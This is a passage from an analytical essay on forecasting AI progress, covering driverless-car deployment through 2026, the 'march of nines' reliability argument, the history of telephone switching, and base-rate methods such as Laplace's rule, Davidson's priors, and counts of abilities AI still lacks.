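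Companies also planned for much larger fleets than they got. strangecosmos points out in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* that Waymo made deals with Jaguar and Chrysler in 2018 for up to 82,000 vehicles, but had only about 2,000 in service seven years later. Several competitors had given up by then. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2021, and in December 2024 General Motors ended the taxi service run by Cruise, a subsidiary once worth $30 billion.

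Waymo started removing safety drivers from its cars in 2020, 34 years after the Carnegie Mellon truck but only about seven after Karpathy's ride. When Patel asked why self-driving had taken a decade, Karpathy objected that it still wasn't finished, because by self-driving he means a world where people don't have to get a driving licence.

### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo's paid rides in the United States rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. They doubled about every six and a half months, and at that rate would have reached a million a week by mid-October. In February the company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had forecast more than a million by the end of the year in an interview reported in Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). But on 17 November a spokesperson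 still put the figure at "over half a million", as FutureSearch notes.

The service kept expanding in other ways. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) counts 15 US cities, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the fleet at 4,488 vehicles. Waymo's weekly driverless miles grew by about half between the second quarter and late November, to 6 million, though many of those miles were empty. The most detailed figures come from California, where Waymo has to report to the state's utilities regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, summarises them for July to September 2026:

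| Waymo in California, third quarter of 2026 | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless rides | 4.08 million | September's 1.53 million were a record, 50% up on a year earlier |
| Miles driven | 33.3 million | 47.9% without a rider |
| Stops for remote assistance | 161,824 | One every 206 miles or so |
| Collisions, including minor contact | 201 | One every 166,000 miles or so |

At a remote-assistance stop, a person helps the car from a distance, for instance by choosing a lane or drawing a path for it. Karpathy told Patel that this help makes driverless cars "a little bit deceiving", and that companies had only moved the person out of sight. He also said that he knew nothing specific about Waymo's system. Judging by the California figures, people seem to do less than he suspected. Even if every stop happened on a different ride, 96 percent of rides would have had none. But the count may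 not include help that people give while a car is moving.

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into active construction zones, and the company then stopped freeway driving across the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had already kept its cars off freeways for more than two months earlier that year. It also issued two recalls, one because its cars entered closed lanes and one because they handled police hand signals badly. In one case, a car followed an officer's directions and then had a collision after something briefly hid the officer. Federal investigators are also asking why Waymo cars pass stopped school buses. Most of those violations happened after the company said it had updated its software to address the problem.

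Waymo's cars handle most driving well but still get some rare situations wrong, and a fix doesn't always work the first time. In 2019, a reader offered Brooks a ride in a Tesla on a motorway to show him how far the technology had come. Brooks replied that good average performance doesn't show how well a car handles edge cases (rare and awkward situations), and that these were the reason deployment was delayed.

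Tesla's service is newer and has grown less evenly. Musk had planned for 500 cars in Austin by the end of 2025, but in June 2026 only about 20 were running without supervision. By 17 November Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles registered in Texas and Waymo had 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though a registered car isn't necessarily carrying riders. In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous taxi miles, while Waymo has passed 200 million. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, couldn't establish whether Tesla's total includes miles with a human supervisor.

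Driverless cars are not yet a large part of transport, or clearly a viable business. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, while Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips worldwide, about 900 times as many. The division of Alphabet that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). The division includes other businesses, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much of the loss is Waymo's, but the result is consistent with Karpathy's view that these cars are not yet economical.

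Whether the wait for driverless cars is over depends on what counts as success, as it did for chess. People in central Phoenix can already take a driverless car across town. Engineers call this Level 4 automation, meaning the car needs no driver within certain areas and conditions. No car has yet reached Level 5, the ability to drive itself anywhere a person could drive. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of Waymo, avoids predicting when one will.

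### The march of nines

Karpathy's explanation for the long wait is what he calls the "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99 percent of the time has two, and so on. He says every nine takes the same amount of work:

work = cost of one nine × log₁₀(starting failure rate ÷ final failure rate)

Suppose a demonstration car fails on one drive in ten, and a taxi service can tolerate one failure in 100,000 drives. The failure rate must fall tenfold four more times. If each of those reductions takes as much work as the demonstration did, the demonstration is only a fifth of the total work, though the car succeeds on nine drives out of ten and looks almost finished.

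The extra work is also hard for passengers to notice. Out of 1,000 drives, the second nine prevents 90 failures, the third prevents nine, and the fourth prevents about one. Someone who takes the car to work and back each day would notice the second nine within weeks but might need years to notice the fourth.

Each additional nine of reliability is hard to reach partly because engineers have to find a failure before they can fix it, and rare failures take a lot of driving to find. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year for fifty years covers 600,000 miles. Waymo's fleet now covers ten times that in a week, so it should meet a once-in-a-lifetime situation about ten times a week. A company with a dozen test cars might wait years to see the same situation once. Later nines could therefore come faster for a company whose fleet is growing.

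Karpathy's rule is an engineer's rule of thumb, and he is vague about the numbers behind it. He recalls "maybe three nines or two nines" of progress in his five years at Tesla, or one every 20 to 30 months. In June 2025 Electrek estimated that Tesla's software drove a few hundred miles between critical interventions and needed to reach tens of thousands. Going from 300 miles to 30,000 takes two nines, or about three to five years at Karpathy's pace. But Tesla took the safety monitors out of some of its Austin cars only seven months after Electrek's estimate. Its software may have improved faster than the pace Karpathy recalled, or it may have been much more reliable in its Austin service area than on roads in general. Tesla may also have accepted more risk than Electrek thought wise.

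Counting nines also requires a definition of failure. Waymo's service in California has between one and two nines if a ride fails whenever the car needs remote help, but more than four if only collisions count as failures, since there was about one collision for every 20,000 rides. Karpathy and Waymo could therefore agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about how many more nines are needed.

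### Reliability over many steps

The same arithmetic applies to any job with many steps where one mistake spoils the result. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then

chance of finishing n steps without a mistake = pⁿ

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
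| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. Each tenfold cut in the error rate lets the system do a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

This connects Karpathy's rule to METR's time horizon, the length of task that models complete half the time. Each extra nine of reliability corresponds to a tenfold longer horizon, which takes about 3.3 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, models gain a nine about every 13 months, roughly twice as fast as Karpathy remembers at Tesla. So rapid growth in task length and slow gains in reliability can be two measures of the same progress.

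The formula also gives a rough length for the second wait in software. Suppose a model has just reached the point where it can do some task half the time. To succeed 99 percent of the time, it has to make mistakes about 69 times less often, because

ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 69

That is about six doublings of the time horizon, or two years at four months each. Reaching 99.9 percent would take a little over three years. If success falls more gradually with task length than the formula implies, the waits would be longer. The waits are still much shorter than the one for driverless cars, but long enough to matter to someone who sees a model complete a day's work in a demonstration and expects to stop checking its output next month.

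All this assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake on one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the next. Real errors tend to cluster. In an extreme case, a system gets every step wrong on one task in a hundred and makes no mistakes on the others. Its success rate per step is still 99 percent, but it completes 99 percent of its 100-step tasks instead of 37 percent. If a company knows where failures cluster, it can avoid those conditions. Waymo limits its cars to areas it has mapped in detail, and it kept running on city streets after it stopped using freeways. But every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a mistake in one is likely to be a mistake in all of them. The November recalls covered Waymo's whole fleet.

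The formula also assumes that mistakes are never corrected. Suppose a system gets 99 percent of steps right, notices nine out of ten of its mistakes and redoes those steps, again with 99 percent success. Only about 0.11 percent of steps stay wrong, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 percent to 90 percent. Noticing and redoing nine mistakes in ten therefore helps about as much as cutting the original error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and it may be much easier.

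This only helps with mistakes that someone can still undo, such as code that fails a test. A collision can't be undone, so a car has to detect trouble beforehand, and remote assistance is one way of doing that. Waymo's cars in California stopped for help about 800 times for every collision.

Whatever caused a system to make a mistake can also keep it from noticing the mistake. If a model misunderstands what a customer wants, it may write a program that does the wrong thing and then write tests that the program passes. Its checks then aren't independent of its mistakes, and it will catch far fewer than nine in ten of them.

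### How typical is driving?

Brooks thinks driving is typical, or even one of the easier cases. In his 2019 post he argued that a machine with general human-level intelligence should be able to drive a car, so AGI can't arrive before cars that can drive themselves anywhere. He noted that Urmson, an insider and an enthusiast, had come to expect driverless cars to spread over "the next 30 to 50 years". If Urmson is right, most forecasts of AGI were far too early.

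This argument equates the date when a machine can do something with the date when the machine is everywhere. Urmson was describing how driverless cars would be phased in across the country, which takes factories, permits and money as well as ability. A machine could be able to drive anywhere long before anyone had built enough cars. When a reader quoted interviews in which Urmson expected tens of thousands of driverless vehicles within about five years, Brooks replied that those would work only in limited areas. Brooks was closer to the truth about the near future. Seven years later, Waymo and Tesla have about 6,000 vehicles between them. But Brooks also expected driverless cars to depend on changes to the roads, and Waymo's now drive on ordinary streets in 15 cities.

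The AI researcher Paul Christiano draws a milder conclusion and rejects the story that experts were wildly overoptimistic about self-driving cars. In 2016 he bet at even odds that people would be able to hail them in ten US cities by July 2023, and he lost. About a dozen people took the other side, because almost everyone he talked to thought 50 percent was too high. The three who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. The only evidence he sees for overoptimism is vague headlines, Elon Musk's statements, and company valuations that even a modest chance of success could justify.

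His sample is small and consists of people he happened to know. Urmson and Karpathy were at least as well informed, and both had expected driverless cars too soon. Still, the bets are better evidence of opinion in 2016 than the headlines are, because people who expected driverless cars everywhere by 2020 wouldn't have bet against him.

When he lost, Christiano also made a new forecast. In the summer of 2023, he gave even odds that members of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the fifty largest US cities by about January 2026. Waymo was carrying passengers in ten cities by late March 2026, but one of them, Orlando, isn't among the fifty largest, so his condition took slightly longer to meet. He was off by only a few months, while forecasts about self-driving cars have often been off by years. But the cars were already running in Phoenix by 2023, so he was forecasting how quickly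 a working service would spread.

He advises expecting a big gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" in other kinds of AI, but not assuming that every job is like driving. Most minutes of driving are easy, and the driver's main task is to avoid a disaster in the few that aren't. Software engineers, by contrast, can think for an hour, run a test and try again.

Patel put similar objections to Karpathy. He suggested that much of the delay for driverless cars came from developing basic perception and common sense, which today's general models already have. Putting a model to work in a new field might then be like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city's streets to offering its first paid ride there in a few months. Patel also pointed out that another copy of a model costs far less than another car.

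Karpathy agreed about the cost and said "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. But he doubted that models have as much common sense as Patel assumed, and he didn't accept that software is safe to get wrong. A bug in a hobby project is harmless, but one in a large company's code can leak millions of people's personal details. For this reason, he thinks professional software has its own march of nines.

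They may both be right about different programs. A developer can release a game with a few bugs and fix them the following week, but the software that runs a hospital's drug pumps has to work the first time. The second wait therefore depends on the kind of software, and models are likely to work unsupervised on games years before anyone lets them do so on drug pumps.

### Telephone operators and programmers

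Factors other than reliability can also delay the adoption of a technology that works. Almon Strowger patented an automatic telephone switch in 1891, and an exchange in La Porte, Indiana, began using his system the following year. AT&T, which ran most of the US network, didn't start replacing the operators in its own exchanges until 1919. It converted its last manual exchange in 1978, 86 years after La Porte.

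The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied why AT&T took so long to automate the work of its telephone operators. The operators, most of them young women, connected each call by plugging a cord into a board, and AT&T had built nearly every other part of its business around them. Before AT&T could automate their work, it had to adapt both the switches and the company, and customers needed dial telephones and had to learn to use them.

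At first, automatic switches also paid for themselves only in large cities. An exchange with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible pairs of callers, while one with 10,000 has about 50 million. Connecting calls by hand therefore became much harder as cities grew, but a village could manage with one operator. As the switches got cheaper, AT&T installed them in smaller places, and by 1940 automatic switches served more than half of the US network.

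Technical problems accounted for some of the first 27 years, since a switch that suited a small town in Indiana couldn't yet handle Manhattan. But the wait from 1919 to 1978 was mostly due to costs and organisation, and a better switch would have shortened it only by being cheaper or easier to fit into the existing system. Anyone forecasting from the 1892 demonstration would have needed to know about AT&T's billing and its customers' telephones as well as its switches.

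Programming at AI companies has changed much faster. By Anthropic's own count, Claude's share of the company's merged code rose from low single digits before February 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026, about 15 months later. The change took about five years if measured from 2021, when GitHub released Copilot, a tool that suggests code as programmers type.

Anthropic faced hardly any of AT&T's obstacles. Programmers already worked on computers, so Anthropic didn't have to install new equipment or teach customers to dial. Its engineers also knew the model better than anyone and could improve it when it caused them problems. Another company might take much longer, especially if it has old software that few people understand and managers who have to approve every new tool.

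The 80 percent figure also measures something less demanding than a driverless taxi ride. A company merges a change when it accepts it into its shared code, usually after tests and often after a person has read it. The closest comparison in driving is the share of miles that software drives while someone sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. Drivers used Tesla's software that way for years before the company ran taxis without a monitor. OpenAI's research agents are a better guide to how much supervision this kind of work still needs. According to Help Net Security, people had to step in on more than half of the agents' longer successful tasks, while at most 4 percent of Waymo's rides in California needed remote help.

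The comparison explains how AI could take over most of the typing at a software company in little more than a year while people kept responsibility for the result. It doesn't prove that cars are more dependable than programming agents, because a ride is much shorter than those tasks and the agents' work was much more varied. Nobody has published a comparable figure for code that is used without human review.

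## Turning past waiting times into a forecast

The simplest way to turn a past wait into a forecast uses only the number of years people have already tried without success. Other methods use how long similar problems took, how far researchers think they have come, or how many abilities machines still lack. The arithmetic is easy in every case, but the estimated chance of AGI (or something close to it) within ten years ranges from under 3 percent to about 90 percent.

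### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His *rule of succession* assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first trial, every value from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The result is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then taking the share of successes. After n years of failure and no successes,

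chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

chance of success within m years = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

The second formula comes from multiplying the chances of failing in each of the m years. Most of the terms cancel, leaving (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1) as the chance of failing in all m years.

AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2026 the field has gone 70 years without AGI as most people define it. With n = 70, Laplace's formula gives a 1 in 72 chance (1.4 percent) of success in 2027 and a 10 in 81 chance (about 12 percent) within ten years. Lindy's Law, which Scott Alexander applied to the next AI breakthrough, is almost the same rule. For something nine years old, Laplace's formula gives a 23 percent chance of ending within three years, compared with Alexander's figure of 25 percent.

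Chess is a useful test of the rule because we know that a machine, Deep Blue, beat the world champion in a match in May 1997. At the end of 1996, there had been 39 years of failure, counting from 1957, when a program first played like a beginner. The rule would therefore have given a 1 in 41 chance, or 2.4 percent, that a machine would win such a match the following year.

One surprise doesn't refute the rule, since events with a 2.4 percent chance sometimes happen. The more serious problem is that its forecast kept falling while chess programs were gaining about 43 rating points a year. The rule gives 8 percent for the year after 1967, 4.5 percent after 1977 and 3 percent after 1987, because it lowers the forecast after every failure, however narrow. Anyone who knew that Deep Blue had been level with Kasparov after four games in 1996, and that Hsu's team was building a stronger version,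 should have given it much more than a 2.4 percent chance of winning.

The rule does even worse at the start, when n = 0. It gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and 91 percent within ten, which would have supported Simon's ten-year forecast for chess.

### Davidson's lower starting point

In *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson rejects the plain rule for this reason. The rule implies that the researchers at Dartmouth should have given themselves even odds of building AGI within a year, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. The early figures also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. With one trial a year, the chance of success in the first ten years is 91 percent, but it rises to 99 percent with one a month and drops to 83 percent with one every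 two years. After 70 years the length of a trial hardly matters, but the excessive early optimism still inflates the later forecasts.

Davidson replaces the 50 percent with a lower *first-trial probability*, the chance that the first year of work succeeds. If that chance is 1 in N, and we keep Laplace's one imaginary success, then after n failed years

chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (N + n)

chance of success within m years = m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

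Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's central choice is N = 300, which is equivalent to giving AGI, in 1956, about an even chance of arriving within 300 years. After 64 years of failure up to the end of 2020, this choice gives a chance of 16 ÷ 379, or 4.2 percent, that AGI arrives by the end of 2036. Laplace's rule gives 20 percent.

He based his choice of N on four reference classes:

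| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | About 1/300; 1/50 if optimistic |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten under way, with less than half of one expected per decade | Below 1/100 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | Below 1/130 |
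| Famous mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures solved each year | About 1/170 |

Davidson thinks the first class is the most relevant, but its examples are all successes, so it has the same selection problem as a list of famous milestones. He allows for this in choosing 1/300. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says someone could reasonably disagree with his numbers by a factor of three or more. His preferred range, from 1/1000 to 1/100, gives a 1.5 to 9 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

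Under his formula, decades of failure are weak evidence against AGI if you expected it to take centuries anyway. With N = 300, the 64 years of failure lowered the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. In this framework, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5 percent must be relying mostly on how hard they would have expected AGI to be before anyone tried, and very little on the record since.

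From the end of 2026, the same formula gives 10 ÷ 379, or 2.6 percent, by 2036. The figure has fallen by more than a third because six of the sixteen years have passed. During those years language models went from writing passable paragraphs to solving research problems in mathematics, but they enter the formula as six more failures. Davidson lists this as a weakness of his method, which leaves out all evidence about how close machines are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because AI systems were then so far from AGI, but it may now make them too low.

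### Counting researchers or computing power

Davidson also tried using units other than years as trials. In one version, each 1 percent increase in the total years of work by AI researchers counts as a trial. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 percent a year, while the number of US researchers across all fields had grown by 4.3 percent a year since 1930. AI was therefore accumulating trials faster than a typical field, and his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4 to 8 percent.

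In another version, each 1 percent increase in the computing power behind the largest training run counts as a trial. A tenfold increase then contains about 231 trials, however long it takes. Training compute grows much faster now than in the 1980s, so a year contains three to six times as many trials. This version gave 15 percent, partly because Davidson also considered a much later starting date, when computers comparable to the brain first became affordable.

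He then combined the three versions, giving some weight to the possibility that nobody will ever build AGI. The result was an 8 percent probability of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives the probabilities for later dates as about 11 percent by 2050 and 20 percent by 2100.

Davidson's cautious scenario assumed that the largest training run of 2036 would cost $100 million and that computation would be a hundred times cheaper than in 2020, enough to buy about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. According to Epoch AI, xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025. Developers therefore went through nearly all of that scenario's trials in five years instead of sixteen, without producing AGI by Davidson's definition.

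When the forecast starts from Grok 4, the compute version with N = 300 and a 1956 start gives about a 5 percent chance of AGI by the time someone completes a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which Epoch AI expects to be possible by 2030. Counting computing power therefore gives about twice the chance over four years that counting calendar years gives over ten. Which measure to use depends on whether progress comes mainly from computing power, which the formula can't determine.

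### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

The best data in Davidson's table are about mathematics, though he considers them the least relevant to AGI. As Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, explains, AI Impacts listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when someone posed each one and when, if ever, someone resolved it. The Kaplan-Meier method then gave the share still open after any number of years. A curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the results closely, so about half the conjectures are still open after 117 years and a quarter after 234:

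chance of a solution within m years = 1 − 2^(−m ÷ 117)

This comes to 0.6 percent for one year and 5.8 percent for ten. Unlike in Laplace's rule, the chance doesn't fall as a conjecture ages, so one that has been open for two centuries is as likely to be resolved next year as one posed last week.

Bergal warns of several biases. Wikipedia's editors may be more likely to mention an old conjecture if someone eventually solved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short. Very hard conjectures also tend to become famous, so the estimate may be too long for ordinary conjectures. Few conjectures in the sample are old enough to show much about the longest waits.

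### Open problems that AI systems have solved

The 0.6 percent is based on a period when only people solved conjectures. That began to change in the winter of 2025–26, mostly with problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how two hobbyists in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, gave batches of these problems to a language model. They announced a success on Christmas morning, but within hours someone found that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. In early January they used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve another, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

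More important results followed. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers said he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the three-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, which he said he had found with Claude Fable 5. In December Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) reported AI proofs of the three-dimensional case of Hadwiger's 1957 conjecture and of a 1979 conjecture by Leslie Valiant. If those proofs hold up, they ended waits of about seventy and nearly fifty years.

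At the old rate, any one of these conjectures had less than a 1 in 150 chance of being solved in 2026. But if there are 300 famous open conjectures, the old rate predicts nearly two solutions in an ordinary year, so a couple of solutions would be little evidence that the rate had changed. Companies also announce successes and seldom mention failures. Some results still needed checking in October, when בליזובסקי (2026) noted in *בינה מלאכותית ובעיות המתמטיקה של ארדוש* that mathematicians or proof-checking software had verified some of the proofs, but that the most prominent ones hadn't yet been peer reviewed by a journal.

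To estimate a rate, we need to know how many problems the machines tried. Google DeepMind published this number for its agent AlphaProof Nexus, which writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check them. According to *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), the agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopaedia of number sequences.

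Nine out of 353 is 2.5 percent, and solving that share would take more than four years at 0.6 percent a year. But Erdős problems aren't a fair match for the conjectures on Wikipedia, because many are obscure and some had hardly been tried. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of Erdős problems, and he changed 111 from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, when the list had fewer than a thousand entries. That is over 6 percent of the list a year, before AI was solving many of the problems, though some of the changes came from finding old proofs. So 0.6 percent a year was far too low for Erdős problems even without AI.

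*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gives a fairer comparison. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. Five AI systems tried all 68 without human help, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3 percent), and the other four solved none.

Solving two of the 68 problems in a single test matches about five years of solutions at the old rate. With only two successes, though, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 10 percent. It also can't be treated as a yearly rate, because running the same model again on the other 66 problems would probably solve few of them, so further progress depends on better models or bigger budgets.

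Still, the conditions behind the half-life have changed. For centuries a conjecture had to wait until a capable person chose to spend months on it, whereas a company can now have a machine try hundreds in one project. The change is uneven. Most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have proved more accessible to language models than other areas, according to Quanta Magazine. DeepMind's agent failed on most of the problems it tried, and it still cannot solve problems that require extensive new theory. For problems of that kind, the old rate may still be a reasonable guide.

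A forecaster in 2024 could not have predicted this from the half-life, however carefully AI Impacts had measured it. The evidence was in other data, such as language models' rising scores on difficult mathematics tests. Anyone who uses a base rate should therefore also check whether the conditions that produced it still hold.

### The share of the distance covered

Robin Hanson tried to use what experts know about their own fields. In Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he guessed that research on probability in AI, the area he knew best, had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years. Several colleagues with as much experience roughly agreed, and none had noticed progress speeding up. If a field has covered a fraction f of the distance in T years and continues at the same speed,

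years remaining = T × (1 − f) ÷ f

With T = 20, this gives 380 years at 5 percent and 180 years at 10 percent. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe many centuries.

Over the next five years he put the same question to researchers in other areas. He asked them to judge their field as people had understood it twenty years earlier, so that they wouldn't redefine it around whatever had gone well. Melanie Mitchell estimated 5 percent for analogical reasoning. Aaron Dollar said less than 1 percent for robots grasping and handling objects, but had noticed progress speeding up. Boi Faltings said machines had surpassed people more than twenty years before in constraint satisfaction, which covers problems such as fitting lessons into a school timetable.

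Claire Cardie's answer is the easiest to check. In 2013 she estimated that natural language processing had come 20 percent of the way to human level in twenty years. At that rate, the rest would take another eighty years, until 2093. Ten years later, GPT-4 could translate, summarise and answer questions about almost any text. Whether that was fully human-level is debatable, but it was clearly much more progress than the further 10 percent the formula predicts.

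The method also gives very different results with other groups of experts. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculated the median wait that their answers imply, counting from 2020:

| Who answered | Years from 2020 to human-level AI |
|---|---|
| About 15 experts whom Hanson asked | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in their field (8 people) | 142 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 |
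| 2016 survey, less than 10 years in their field | 24 |

Newer researchers may overrate recent advances. But most progress may also have been recent, in which case researchers who arrived late would correctly remember a faster average rate of progress. Two thirds of respondents to the 2016 survey said progress in their field was accelerating, and the formula doesn't account for this.

Even an expert who judges the distance correctly can get the date badly wrong if the inputs grow exponentially. Suppose a task needs a thousand times the computing power available today, and computing power doubles every two years. After ten years, computing power has grown 32-fold, so researchers have covered about 3 percent of the distance. The formula then gives more than 300 further years, although researchers will reach the goal in ten more.

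AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that people may mix two scales when they answer. They may describe progress so far as a share of the whole distance and expect that share to keep growing exponentially, but not call steady exponential growth "acceleration". If so, Hanson's experts could have reported no acceleration and still expected their fields to cover the whole distance much sooner than his calculation implies.

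Erdil cites Hanson's estimate to show why he distrusts extrapolation for tasks that AI can't yet do at all. Benchmark scores have repeatedly stayed low for years and then risen quickly. If a robot scores close to zero on a test of housework, a straight line through its scores will put success centuries away, even if they are about to rise quickly.

### Which trend to extend

Hanson's critics also need a trend to base their forecasts on. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) considered several ways to forecast when AI will be able to do all remote work, meaning every job that people can do from home on a computer. Extending the slow change in labour's share of the US economy gives a forecast of a century or more. He preferred to estimate when the annual revenue of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, would reach $20 trillion, roughly what the world pays people for remote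 work each year.

If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualized revenue had grown by a roughly constant amount, about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil assumed something in between, with growth slowing as revenue rises. His median estimate for full automation was about twenty years, with a 30 percent chance of it happening within ten. He cited internet companies as a precedent for a slowdown, because their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly.

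So far the slowdown hasn't come. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $96.2 billion, up 106 percent in a year. Annualized revenue had risen by about $200 billion, compared with $80 billion on the straight line. If it kept growing by 106 percent a year, it would reach $20 trillion in early 2032, close to the fastest of Erdil's forecasts. But customers buy chips partly for what they expect AI to do later, so revenue could grow much faster than AI's abilities.

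### Counting the missing abilities

Another method is to list the abilities machines still lack and estimate how quickly they gain new ones. In the interview with Patel, Besiroglu said that over the past decade or so AI had gained a major new ability about once every three years. His examples were playing complex games, using language and, more recently, abstract reasoning with some coding and mathematics. He suggested three abilities that might still be missing for remote work: staying coherent over very long tasks, acting autonomously, and understanding images, sound and text together as well as a person does. At that rate, AI would take about nine years to gain all three.

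Besiroglu also measured progress by computing power, which gave a longer wait. The computing power used in training runs had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude over the same period, or about three for each ability, so three more abilities would need another nine. He thought it might grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres and power plants took up a sizeable share of world output. That is enough for one more ability, and at fivefold growth a year it would be used up in four to six years. The other two would have to come from much slower growth or from better methods. This helps explain why he and Erdil expected a wait of more than nine years. Erdil's date was around 2045, and Besiroglu's was about five years earlier.

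The nine years are only an average. Suppose that each ability takes three years on average but arrives at random, with the same chance in every month. If researchers find the three one after another, then

chance of all three within m years = 1 − e^(−m ÷ 3) × (1 + m ÷ 3 + (m ÷ 3)² ÷ 2)

For five years this gives about 23 percent. If researchers instead pursue all three at once, and each has its own average wait of three years, then

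chance of all three within m years = (1 − e^(−m ÷ 3))³

This gives 53 percent, and the average wait for the last of the three falls to five and a half years. The result depends heavily on the number of missing abilities:

| Missing abilities | Chance within 5 years, one after another | Chance within 5 years, all at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 81% |
| 2 | 50% | 66% |
| 3 | 23% | 53% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 28% |

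Besiroglu's figure fits the one-after-another column better. It covers the whole field, where many groups already working on different problems at the same time together produced one big advance every three years. Starting a separate three-year wait for each of the three abilities at once assumes that the field has become up to three times as productive. That could be true, since far more people and money now go into AI, but the past rate doesn't show it.

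Nobody has a rule for what counts as one ability. Coherence over long tasks and autonomy might turn out to be the same ability, which would leave two items and raise the five-year chance from 23 to 50 percent. Someone could also divide autonomy into planning, learning from mistakes and knowing when to ask for help.

Dividing the abilities more finely changes the forecast, even if we divide past and future abilities the same way. Suppose we split each one in half, so that six remain and a new one arrives every year and a half. The average wait is still nine years, but the chance of getting all six within five drops to 12 percent, because several small waits rarely all turn out to be short. Two forecasters could agree about everything that has happened and still give chances that differ by a factor of two because one of them wrote a more detailed list. The list may also leave out abilities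 that people will notice only when a machine with all the others still can't do the job.

The chance that AI gains the same three abilities within ten years is 65 percent if they must come one after another and 90 percent if they can be developed in parallel. For AGI over the same period, Laplace's rule gives 12 percent and Davidson's calendar-year version gives 2.6 percent. Remote work is a somewhat easier target than AGI, but most of the gap comes from the choice of evidence, since Besiroglu's rate is based on a decade of successes and Laplace's rule starts from seventy years without AGI.

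### The 2025 tests in late 2026

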